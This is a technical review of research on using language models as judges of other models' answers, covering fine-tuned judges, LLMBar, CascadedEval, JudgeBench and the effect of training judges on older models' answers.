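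Huang and colleagues rightly conclude that fine-tuned judges rely on superficial features, but two of the general models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, did too. GPT-3.5's score is low partly because the filter removed pairs that ChatGPT could judge, but Llama-2-Chat was not used in the filtering and did no better. Huang and colleagues did not test the base models, Vicuna and LLaMA, on LLMBar, so there is no way to tell whether training the models as judges created the preference for polish or just failed to remove it.

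The result for Prometheus is also too harsh, because the model again had to judge two answers at once. Zeng and colleagues instead had the 13-billion-parameter version score each answer separately, using a rubric about following instructions, and counted equal scores as half right. It reached 47.7% on the adversarial pairs, and 59.7% when it also had a reference answer by GPT-4.

### Single criteria and better prompts

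Sometimes a user cares about only one quality, such as whether an answer is true. Huang and colleagues tested the judges on this kind of task with three benchmarks. In HaluEval, the judge decides whether an answer contains invented facts. In ToxicChat, it spots toxic conversations, and in SALAD-Bench, it picks the safer of two answers.

Prometheus did poorly on HaluEval, even though it was trained on 1,000 different criteria and could score one answer at a time. With a rubric about factuality, its accuracy was 44.5 to 51.0% on the three parts of HaluEval. With its original rubric, it scored 46.6 to 53.4%, so the specific rubric made it slightly worse. GPT-4 scored 72.0 to 84.5%. Part of that gap must come from knowledge, because a 7-billion-parameter model cannot spot a false claim about something it never learned, and the prompt contained no reference answer. Even so, a judge that was using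 the rubric should have improved somewhat with one focused on factual errors.

The paper says that Auto-J, too, did about the same with and without a prompt for the specific quality. This is true on HaluEval and ToxicChat, where the differences were under 2 points. It isn't true on SALAD-Bench, the one test of the three that uses pairs. There the safety prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.77% to 86.88%, so it had not stopped responding to instructions altogether. (GPT-3.5 scored 98.75%, and GPT-4 got every pair right.)

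The team also tried to improve the prompts in two common ways, by asking the judge to write its reasoning before the verdict and by showing it a few worked examples. Asking for reasoning lowered the accuracy of JudgeLM and PandaLM by about a point or less. Worked examples left PandaLM almost unchanged, but on PandaLM's test they cut JudgeLM's accuracy from 68.17% to 41.14%. On the same test, asking for reasoning raised GPT-3.5 from 64.36% to 69.97% and GPT-4 from 74.07% to 77.08%, but worked examples lowered GPT-4 to 64.86%.

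Being able to use a better prompt matters most on pairs like those in LLMBar. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of rules, starting with putting instruction-following above everything else. They also had it write up to three questions for judging answers to each particular instruction, and its own answer for comparison. Together these changes raised its accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 73.1% to 82.8%. Reasoning before the verdict did not help on these pairs, because GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer in its reasoning.

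### Is a fine-tuned judge just a classifier?

Huang and colleagues attribute all these failures to training on one judging task with one prompt template, which they argue turns a chat model into a classifier that writes its label in words. A classifier takes input in one fixed form and assigns it one of a few labels, using whatever features separated those labels in its training data. It can't follow instructions for many different tasks, as a chat model can.

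To test this, they trained three kinds of judge on each of the four projects' data. The first was Vicuna, trained in the usual way to write its verdict. The second was Vicuna with its output layer replaced by one that returns only a label or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a model about a twentieth of Vicuna's size that reads text but isn't built to write it.

The version of Vicuna that returned only labels did as well as the one that generated text. DeBERTa came close to both except on Auto-J's test, probably because many of the texts in it exceeded DeBERTa's input limit. If judging drew on the general abilities of a chat model, the version that generated text should have done best.

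The three judges also agreed with each other. On Prometheus's test, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.95 to 0.98, while their correlations with GPT-4's scores were about 0.63. Some agreement is inevitable because all three learned from the same labels. But if each judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.87 with the labels, as Prometheus's did, and the judges made unrelated errors, their correlation with each other would be 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.76. The actual correlations are much higher, so the judges must have been making the same errors.

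The trained judges probably shared those errors because they had picked up the same cues in the data, which GPT-4 wasn't using. Faulty labels could also explain the errors. Each label is the score that GPT-4 was told to write an answer for, and if some answers missed their target, three good judges would all depart from the label in the same way. But then GPT-4 should depart from it too, at least some of the time. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the labels, so if its errors were unrelated to the trained judges' errors, its correlation with those judges would be 0.87 × 0.74, or 0.64, which is almost exactly what the team found.

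This is strong evidence about in-domain tests but weaker evidence about other texts, because two judges can do equally well on familiar data for different reasons and then perform differently elsewhere. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the DeBERTa judge averaged about 40%, which is below chance but better than all four of the larger fine-tuned chat models. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to write fluent, wordy text also comes to prefer such text when it judges.

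### Does this apply to Prometheus 2?

The study did not test Prometheus 2, and one of its main findings does not apply to that model. Prometheus 2 learned both to score single answers and to compare two, so its performance does not collapse on comparisons. It still learned both formats through fixed prompts, and how well it would perform on a third is unknown.

Prometheus 2 also did better on unfamiliar data than the classifier argument implies. Kim and colleagues included Auto-J's test among their benchmarks, and Auto-J scored 76.64% on it with ties left out. The 7B version of Prometheus 2 came within 2 points of that score, although it has about half as many parameters as Auto-J and had not been trained on data of that kind. The 8x7B version beat Auto-J by 3 points. On Preference Bench, Prometheus 2's own test, Auto-J was 12 points behind the 7B version.

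PairRM, a trained comparison model with only 0.4 billion parameters (about the size of DeBERTa), scored 84.62% on HHH Alignment, 10 points above the 7B judge. On MT-Bench and Auto-J's test it scored only 59%, which was 12 and 16 points below the 7B judge. This suggests that a larger model can judge unfamiliar pairs better than a small classifier, though the comparison is rough because PairRM learned from different data.

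The doubts about criteria are harder to dismiss. The first Prometheus learned from the same 1,000 criteria as Prometheus 2 and still could not judge factuality. There is a little evidence that Prometheus 2 is better. On HHH Alignment, training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 13 points on helpfulness, 10 on harmlessness and 13 on honesty, and lowered it by 5 on the remaining pairs. But each category has only about 55 pairs, and an answer that is better in general will often be more honest too. Kim and colleagues did not use LLMBar, and because GPT-4 wrote all the answers in their training pairs, the judge had little practice at rejecting a polished but worse answer. For a user who needs that ability, it is safer to assume that Prometheus 2 is weak at it until a test shows otherwise.

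### CascadedEval: sending the doubtful cases to GPT-4

A judge that does well on familiar texts and poorly on others is still useful if it can indicate which of its judgments are likely to be unreliable. Huang and colleagues propose CascadedEval, in which the fine-tuned judge assesses every pair and GPT-4 reassesses the pairs it was least certain about.

They measure certainty from the probabilities with which the judge writes its output. At each step, a language model gives every word (or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The measure is the average entropy of these probabilities:

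SE(y | x, θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(yₜ = v) log p(yₜ = v)

Here x is the input, y the judgment, θ the judge's weights, T the number of steps in the output, and v runs over the vocabulary. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy of that step is 0.06. If both have 50%, it is 0.69. A low value therefore means that the judge is sure. (The paper nevertheless treats high scores as the confident ones, so the team must have reversed the sign somewhere.)

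Some texts are easy to predict for any model, so a low entropy need not come from the training in judging. The second version of the measure therefore subtracts the entropy of the base model:

SE-Cali = SE(judge) − SE(base model)

If the judge's entropy is 0.2 and the base model's is 0.9, the difference is −0.7, and the judge's certainty comes from its fine-tuning. If the base model's entropy is 0.25, fine-tuning has added almost no certainty, and the judge may well never have learned to assess that kind of pair.

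SE-Cali helps identify the judgments that are more likely to be right. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM was right on 79.76% of the half with the more certain SE-Cali scores, compared with 67.54% of a random half. Subtracting the base model's entropy hardly mattered, though. Across the four tests, plain entropy was slightly better for JudgeLM and slightly worse for Auto-J, so a user could skip running a second model.

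In the main experiment, GPT-4 judged the less certain half of the pairs. Part of any improvement therefore comes from using GPT-4 on half of the pairs, regardless of which half. The third column of the table shows the expected accuracy if that half were chosen at random, which is the average of the two models' accuracies.

| Test | JudgeLM alone | Random half to GPT-4 (expected) | Less certain half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
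|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.81 | 90.8 | 96.35 | 98.75 |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.39 | 83.3 | 84.53 | 84.24 |
| PandaLM's test | 68.17 | 72.0 | 75.08 | 75.78 |
| Auto-J's test | 45.33 | 51.1 | 54.09 | 56.90 |

(Some of these scores differ by a few points from those in the paper's cross-tests, so they are best compared only with each other.)

JudgeLM improved by 7.8 points on average. Sending a random half of the cases to GPT-4 would have gained about 4.6 of those points, and choosing which half to send added the other 3.2. Auto-J's gain split in almost the same way. The combination came within about 3 points of GPT-4 alone on every test, with half as many calls to GPT-4. That was a real saving in 2024, but it is worth less if a cheap general model can do the whole job, and *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) already describes the leading general models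 as competitive with fine-tuned reward models.

The method also depends on the judge being uncertain when it is wrong. Huang and colleagues did not try it on LLMBar, where JudgeLM and Auto-J chose the wrong answer about 70% of the time. If the judges were confident in those choices, CascadedEval would keep the wrong verdicts.

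## JudgeBench: choosing between two answers by the same model

In LLMBar's largest group of hard pairs, the right answer comes from a weak model and the wrong one from a better writer, so a judge that prefers polished writing will choose incorrectly. In JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues tried to remove such differences by taking both answers from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, so that the judge has little besides correctness to base its choice on.

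### How the pairs came about

JudgeBench takes its questions from three existing benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has college-level exam questions in 14 subjects with up to ten options each, LiveBench has logic puzzles and competition maths, and LiveCodeBench has problems from programming contests. Each question has a known answer or automated tests.

Tan and colleagues drew 100 exam questions from each of 14 subjects and had GPT-4o answer each question five times. It gave at least one correct and one incorrect answer to 347 of the 1,400 questions, and each of those can supply a pair. The team kept 11 pairs per subject, or 154 in all. Another 98 pairs on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding brought the total to 350.

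A program marked the answers, and it could mark a correct one wrong because of its formatting. GPT-4o had to end each exam answer by writing its chosen letter five times. On a question about jaw muscles it chose the right option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", which the program could not read. A pair built on that answer would test whether the judge notices a typo. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check every exam, reasoning and maths answer too, and dropped those on which it disagreed with the program.

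This doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to contradict the label. They flagged 14% of JudgeBench's knowledge pairs as probable errors, compared with 3 to 7% in the other categories. Some flags will be false alarms, but a perfect judge would probably score below 95% on the knowledge pairs.

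Tan and colleagues avoided pairing answers by different models because of easy-to-spot errors, differences in style and self-preference. Using one model deals best with self-preference, because a judge that favors GPT-4o's writing would favor it in both answers. It also nearly eliminates differences in average length, with correct answers at 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and incorrect ones at 561. The worry about easy errors is reasonable too. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) paired correct and incorrect answers by different models, and they warn that the large differences in quality can make such pairs fairly easy to judge.

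### The scores

The table shows each judge's consistent accuracy. The general models were prompted to answer the question themselves before comparing the two answers. The fine-tuned judges used their own prompts.

| Judge | All 350 | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.86 | 38.31 | 25.51 | 35.71 | 42.86 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.29 | 41.56 | 39.80 | 50.00 | 23.81 |
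| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.86 | 38.31 | 45.92 | 44.64 | 33.33 |
| Skywork judge 8B, trained from it | 53.43 | 51.30 | 54.08 | 73.21 | 33.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.29 | 51.30 | 48.98 | 60.71 | 52.38 |
| Skywork judge 70B, trained from it | 57.43 | 55.84 | 55.10 | 73.21 | 47.62 |
| Skywork reward model 8B | 62.29 | 59.09 | 64.29 | 76.79 | 50.00 |
| GPT-4o | 56.57 | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 |
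| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.29 | 62.34 | 66.33 | 66.07 | 64.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.14 | 59.09 | 82.65 | 80.36 | 92.86 |
| o3-mini (high) | 80.86 | 67.53 | 89.80 | 87.50 | 100.00 |

The scores of the larger Prometheus 2 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, differ by two pairs. So within months of Prometheus 2's release, a smaller chat model with no training in judging did about as well, at least on questions with a definite answer.

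Training still helped when each judge was compared with its own base model. Skywork's judges beat the Llama models they were made from by 12.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.1 points at 70 billion. Both gained most in maths, 29 points for the 8B judge and 12.5 for the 70B. In coding, the 8B judge did not improve and the 70B judge got two more pairs wrong than its base. The exact gains are uncertain because the maths and coding groups are small and the judges and their bases had different prompts.

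The best scores in the table belong to two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tan and colleagues added both in 2025. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of effort, and its score rose from 70.57% at the lowest to 80.86% at the highest. About three quarters of the gain came from the reasoning and coding pairs. On the knowledge pairs, the score rose only from 63% to 68%, presumably because thinking for longer doesn't help much with a fact the model never learned. General models have since improved a great deal. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 was right on 93.1% of the JudgeBench pairs, though they counted only one order of the two answers.

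### Did Prometheus 2 do worse than guessing?

Tan and colleagues write that every fine-tuned judge except Skywork's fell "significantly below the random baseline" of 50%. That baseline applies only to a guesser that picks the same text in both orders, and these judges often changed their verdicts when the order was swapped.

A fairer baseline for each judge is a guesser that has the same habits but pays no attention to quality. Suppose that it picks the first text with probability *a*, the second with probability *b*, and otherwise (with probability *t*) declares a tie or writes something unreadable. It guesses afresh in each order. It picks the better text both times with probability *ab*, and once alongside a tie (which also counts as a win) with probability *t*(*a* + *b*), so its expected score is:

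*ab* + *t*(*a* + *b*)

Tan and colleagues counted how often each fine-tuned judge gave each verdict in its 700 judgments. The smaller Prometheus 2 picked the first text 395 times and the second 232 times, and 73 of its outputs were unreadable. The formula then gives 0.564 × 0.331 + 0.104 × 0.896, or 28%. (It is not clear how Tan and colleagues scored unreadable outputs. Treating them as ties, as here, gives the guesser a higher score than treating them as wrong.)

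| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Guesser with the same habits | Pairs with inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM 7B | 13.14 | 18.6 | 29.14 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 25.14 | 27.9 | 59.71 |
| JudgeLM 13B | 26.86 | 27.1 | 54.57 |
| JudgeLM 33B | 35.71 | 29.9 | 38.00 |
| Auto-J 13B | 36.57 | 26.8 | 43.71 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 34.86 | 28.0 | 52.29 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 40.29 | 27.7 | 40.00 |
| Skywork judge 8B | 53.43 | 25.0 | 18.86 |
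| Skywork judge 70B | 57.43 | 24.7 | 18.29 |

With 350 pairs, chance alone would move the guesser's score by about 2.4 points either way. PandaLM and the two smaller JudgeLMs therefore show no sign of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Both versions of Prometheus 2 show some ability to do so, and the larger one shows it clearly. The larger one is still a poor judge of these pairs, because tossing a coin once per pair would give more correct verdicts if contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

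The same problem affects how the paper compares reward models with judges. A reward model gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, so its chance level is 50%. The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and Tan and colleagues conclude that these models generally outperform judges that write out a verdict. But the 8B Skywork judge, averaged over both orders, was right 63% of the time, against 62% for the 8B Skywork reward model. The reward model's 9-point lead in consistent accuracy comes entirely from giving the same verdict in both orders. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't mean the reward model is better at recognising a correct answer. On coding, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%.

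### Why the fine-tuned judges scored so low

Tan and colleagues give three reasons in the appendix, which apply to different judges. PandaLM and JudgeLM can process only 2,048 tokens at once, and the question and two answers often exceed that. Tan and colleagues therefore cut off the beginning of each answer, because the final result is usually at the end. As a result, these two judges often had to choose between two conclusions without seeing all of the working. The token limit matters to anyone who wants to use them, but it also means we can learn little from their scores about what training on judgments does in general.

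Some judges also failed to choose an answer. PandaLM declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments, although one answer was always wrong. A third version of Prometheus 2, further trained on another benchmark, produced 246 outputs with no usable verdict, including "10/10" and "Neither A nor B". When Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus 2, they reran the prompt until they got a readable verdict. Tan and colleagues set the judges to choose the most probable word at every step, so a rerun would have produced much the same output.

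The last reason is inconsistency. On 52% of the pairs, the smaller Prometheus 2 gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders or failed to give a verdict in one of them. Its training set had an equal number of winners in each position, but that evidently wasn't enough to remove position bias on pairs this difficult.

Even so, training had made Prometheus 2 a much better judge than its base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Prometheus 2 scored 34.86%, while Mistral scored 7.43% with a simple prompt and 6.57% with the longer prompt that GPT-4o used. With the longer prompt, Mistral declared a tie in 618 of 700 judgments. (The paper compares Mistral's scores with 38.31%, but that is Prometheus 2's score on the knowledge pairs alone.) So the training mostly taught the model to choose an answer instead of declaring a tie, and it still knew only as much about the subjects as a 7-billion-parameter model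 from 2023.

The appendix leaves out another likely handicap, the lack of the reference answer that Prometheus 2 always had in training.

### Judging and solving

Tan and colleagues tested whether it is easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. They had four general models solve the questions behind the pairs and compared the results with the models' scores as judges.

| Model | Solves, all | Judges, all | Solves, maths | Judges, maths | Solves, coding | Judges, coding |
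|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

(The paper prints 63.27% as Llama's score for solving maths, but that cannot be a share of 56 questions. It fits the 98 reasoning questions, so the two figures are probably swapped.)

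Overall, the models' ability to solve problems closely matches their ability to judge answers. The exceptions are coding, where all four models were much better at writing a correct program than at picking one out, and maths, where three of the four were clearly better as judges. An error in a written maths solution may be visible in the text, whereas finding a bug often means tracing what the program would do with an unusual input. Li and colleagues found a similar divide within coding. JEV, a typed decision model that returns a verdict without written reasoning, was right on nearly all pairs in which the bug was visible in the text, but was 21 points behind GPT-6 on the LiveCodeBench pairs.

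The close match between the judging and solving totals is weaker evidence of a link between the two abilities than it looks. The judges were prompted to solve each question first, which ties judging to solving. A solver also gets one attempt while a judge has to be right twice, so equal percentages do not mean equal ability. With only four models, matching totals could hide that a model judges well on one set of questions and solves a different set.

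Krumdick and colleagues have better evidence, because they compared models' ability to answer and to judge question by question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six general models answered them all, and human experts marked the answers. Five of the six models then judged pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the experts' with a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. For Phi 4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.67 and −0.08, so its verdicts were no better than chance on questions it had got wrong.

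On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.83 when it had an expert's reference answer. So although these questions are harder in general, the answers to them were easy enough to assess for a judge that knew the solution. With its own wrong answer as the reference, GPT-4o's kappa fell to 0.16. Prompts that tell a judge to solve the problem first can therefore backfire on the questions where it most needs help.

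This limits small specialised judges that work alone. Examples of judgments can teach a model to commit to a verdict and to keep it when the order of the answers changes, but even 200,000 of them will not teach it organic chemistry. An expert's reference answer can supply the missing knowledge. With one, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, reached a kappa of 0.63 on the questions it could not answer itself, twice what GPT-4o reached without a reference on the questions GPT-4o could not answer. However, someone has to write or check each reference, which is feasible for a fixed set of test questions but not for whatever users ask.

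A judge model's size matters less than whether it can work out the answer, and small models can also get better at this. *CodeJudgeBench* tested 26 judge models on programming tasks and found that small reasoning models such as Qwen3-8B can beat models of up to 70 billion parameters that do not reason at length.

Tan and colleagues draw the more hopeful conclusion that a specialised judge made from a weak model can judge a stronger one. An 8-billion-parameter reward model picked out GPT-4o's correct answers more often than chance and scored higher than GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o had to choose correctly with the two answers shown in either order, and the pairs were unusually hard for GPT-4o in particular.

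### Pairs written by Claude

Every pair in the main set comes from a question that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so GPT-4o is never tested as a judge on questions it always answers correctly. Tan and colleagues suspected that this put it at a disadvantage. They built a second set of 270 pairs in the same way, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers, and ran five judges on both sets.

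| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1 | 32.2 | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 40.9 | 36.7 | −4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.3 | 45.2 | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 53.9 | −2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 | 44.8 | −19.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from first place to third, slightly behind a Llama model that it had beaten by 12 points. The larger share of knowledge questions in the second set explains almost none of the fall. If Claude had kept its original accuracy in each category, the new mix would have lowered its score by only about half a point.

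Self-preference cannot explain this result, because Claude wrote both answers in every pair and favouring its own text would not push it towards either one. The more likely explanation is how the pairs were selected. Claude's own set contains no questions that Claude can answer reliably, while GPT-4o's set contains many, and Claude can easily reject the wrong answers to those. The wrong answers in Claude's set also contain the kinds of mistake that Claude makes, and a model that would write a faulty argument may well accept it when judging.

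The other judges' scores fell too, so Claude's pairs are probably somewhat harder for all judges. But GPT-4o lost less than 3 points, perhaps because it was no longer judging its own mistakes. If a test like this is used to choose between judges, the pairs should come from a model that is not one of the candidates.

A judge's failure to notice its own mistakes could also be mistaken for self-preference in other studies. When Krumdick and colleagues had models mark single answers as correct or incorrect, the models accepted wrong answers more often if they had written them themselves. The team treats this as a sign of self-preference. But the gap narrowed when the judges had an expert's reference answer, as we would expect if part of the problem was that they did not know the right answer.

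## Judges trained on older models' answers and tested on newer ones

Developers train a fine-tuned judge on answers from the models available at the time, but the judge then has to evaluate answers from later models. Prometheus 2, for example, learned only from answers that GPT-4 wrote in 2023. To measure how much this reduces accuracy, Singh and colleagues trained some judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and others on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones, then tested every judge on both sets of answers.

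### Separating new answers from new questions

The study treats a judge's input as a draw from two distributions. The question distribution, 𝒬, covers the subject and difficulty of the questions. The answer distribution, ℛ, covers the ability, style and quirks of the models that write the answers. A judge sees one question and two answers, so its input comes from:

𝒳 = 𝒬 × ℛ × ℛ

After a judge is trained, a new exam can change 𝒬 and a new chatbot can change ℛ. Singh and colleagues changed only one of these at a time.

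The questions came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that JudgeBench also uses. Both come with known answers, so a program can tell which responses are correct. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On the maths problems, four models were right 17 to 26% of the time and became the weak group, while the other five were right 42 to 50% of the time and became the strong group.

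The study is better evidence about stronger answers than about newer ones, because its "old" and "new" models are at most nine months apart. The weak (old) models came out between June and October 2024, and the strong (new) ones between September 2024 and March 2025. The two groups overlap slightly, since Ministral-8B in the weak group is a month newer than the Qwen 2.5 models in the strong group.

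Both answers in a pair come from the same model, as in JudgeBench, so the results show how a new source affects a judge but not how a judge compares texts from two different sources. The weak and strong sets contain the same questions, so harder questions can't explain why a judge does worse on the strong set. The team also never used a judge's base model to write that judge's pairs.

The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. GPT-4o judged every training pair several times, and the team kept the pairs for which GPT-4o gave both correct and incorrect judgments. The team trained some judges with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the correct judgments, some with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the incorrect ones, and some with both at once, weighted equally.

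Each training set had 70,000 pairs for maths and 10,000 for the exam questions, and each test set had 2,500 pairs. All scores are consistent accuracies, meaning a judge had to be right with the two answers shown in either order.

### Four differences between accuracies

J_weak is a judge trained on weak models' answers, and J_strong is one trained on strong models' answers. Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy of J_weak on strong models' answers. The study defines four measures, each the difference between two such accuracies. The last column gives their values for Mistral-24B, trained with DPO and tested on maths problems that were not in its training data.

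| Measure | Definition | Mistral-24B with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof | Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20 |
| RefreshAdvantage | Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) | 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37 |
| BackCompatibility | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) | 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26 |
| CompatibilityShift | Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) | 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43 |

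The judge trained on weak models' answers was 3.2 points worse on strong models' answers than on weak ones. A judge trained on strong models' answers was 3.4 points worse on weak models' answers than on strong ones. The second judge was 4.4 points better than the first on strong models' answers, but 2.3 points worse on weak models' answers.

The next table gives the same measures for all nine combinations of base model and training method on unseen maths problems. The last column shows how far the stale judge outperformed its untrained base model on strong models' answers.

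| Judge | FutureProof | Refresh-Advantage | Back-Compatibility | Compatibility-Shift | Stale judge's lead over its base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.15 | +0.30 | −1.94 | +1.91 | 14.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.47 | +6.97 | +0.20 | −1.30 | 6.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.18 | +3.98 | −0.87 | −1.67 | 27.53 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.02 | +1.99 | −3.31 | −1.28 | 12.77 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.55 | +4.29 | +0.74 | −2.00 | 25.72 |
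| Ministral-8B, both | −3.46 | +7.60 | +2.10 | −2.04 | 24.12 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.92 | +1.13 | −1.64 | −1.85 | 8.54 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.20 | +4.37 | −2.26 | −3.43 | 27.33 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.20 | +5.93 | −2.89 | −2.62 | 27.18 |

Every stale judge did worse on strong models' answers, and every retrained judge beat its stale counterpart on them. With 2,500 pairs in each test set, chance could produce a difference of a point or two between sets, so the smallest drops are weak evidence on their own.

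Ministral-8B gained the most from retraining, 7.6 points with the combined method. The paper's text attributes this gain to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges gain more from new data when they train with DPO. The maths scores don't support that conclusion, since Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points with DPO, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 and Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.0. But on the exam questions, the larger judge gained slightly more with every method.

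### Stale judges or harder answers?

A negative FutureProof score could mean that the judge's training is out of date, or just that strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Singh and colleagues tested the untrained base models on the same pairs, and these did worse on strong models' answers too, even though they had no judge training that could be out of date. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 30.79% to 27.76%, Ministral-8B from 33.81% to 29.14% and Mistral-24B from 40.75% to 38.03%. The average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the judges trained on older models' answers.

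The comparison is rough, because a judge that guesses independently in each order scores 25%, and the two smaller base models were not far above that. But other evidence also suggests that strong models' mistakes are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models, none of them specially trained as judges, mark single answers as correct or incorrect. The judges accepted more of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. So a new source of answers can affect general models too. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that changing the model that wrote the flawed answers shifted general models' accuracies as judges but mostly preserved their ranking.

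RefreshAdvantage is better evidence of staleness because it compares two judges on identical pairs, so harder answers would affect both. But strong models' answers might be better training material, whatever the judge goes on to assess. If that were the whole explanation, the retrained judges would also have improved on weak models' answers. On the maths problems, they gained an average of 4.1 points on strong models' answers but lost 1.1 on weak models' answers. If they gained as much from being more familiar with strong models' answers as they lost from being less familiar with weak models' answers, familiarity accounts for 2.6 of the 4.1 points and better training material for the other 1.5.

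On the exam questions, where Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral AI models, the same calculation attributes only about 1 point to familiarity. The retrained judges gained 2.7 points on strong models' answers and 0.7 on weak ones. The drops in FutureProof were also small, at 0.1 to 1.8 points, and the untrained base models fell by 1.3 and 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that new sources matter less for questions that depend on knowledge than for difficult maths. That may be right, but the exam judges also had only a seventh as many training pairs, and training had improved most of them less, so there was less improvement to lose.

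Staleness therefore makes judges a few points worse over the range tested. The effect may be larger over a wider gap, since the strong models here still got at least half of the maths problems wrong. But a change of source need not do any harm. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's stated probabilities, adjusted using answers by four older models, stayed reliable on Qwen3-1.7B's answers even as further training changed those answers.

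### A stale judge against an untrained one

On strong models' answers, every stale judge beat its own base model, which had no training in judging, by 6 to 28 points. All three stale versions of Ministral-8B also beat the untrained Mistral-24B, which is three times as large. The Ministral judges scored between 41.91% and 54.86%, and Mistral-24B scored 38.03%.

Some of that lead probably comes from the judges giving the same verdict more often when the two answers are swapped, as with the smaller Prometheus 2 on JudgeBench. The published scores don't separate this consistency from accuracy, and they include no general model larger than 24 billion parameters and no reasoning model. GPT-4o wrote the judgments that the judges learned from, but the study doesn't report GPT-4o's own accuracy on the test pairs. The study therefore shows that out-of-date training is much better than none for a small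 model, but not whether a judge trained that way is better than a leading general model.

The base model and training method also mattered more than fresh data. On strong models' answers, the Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on older models' answers scored 65.36%. The same model retrained on strong answers with SFT scored only 47.70%, and the best retrained version of Ministral-8B scored 60.86%. Replacing an old judge's weak base model would probably improve it more than retraining the same base on new answers.

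Retrained judges do nearly as well as old ones, or better, on old answers. On the maths problems, six of the nine retrained judges did worse than the old judges on weak models' answers, but the largest drop was only 3.3 points. On the exam questions, four of the six retrained judges did better. A developer who compares new chatbots with old ones can therefore usually use the retrained judge for both, as long as the two answers in each pair come from the same chatbot.

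### Updating a judge instead of retraining it

Training a judge from scratch for every generation of models is expensive, so the team trained the stale DPO judges further on strong models' answers to the maths problems, for about 1,000 steps beyond the original 2,800. They report that this brought the judges close to the ones trained from scratch on strong answers, but the scores in the paper's appendix show that it did not.

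| Accuracy on strong models' answers | Stale | Updated | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.94 | 37.22 | 40.91 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.86 | 54.84 | 59.15 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.36 | 66.08 | 69.73 |

The updated judges were still about 4 points behind the retrained ones. The misreading seems to come from how the paper calculates RefreshAdvantage for the updated judges. It subtracts the stale judge's accuracy from theirs, which gives 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7. The values near zero mean that the update barely improved accuracy on new answers, but the paper's interpretation is that retraining from scratch has no advantage left.

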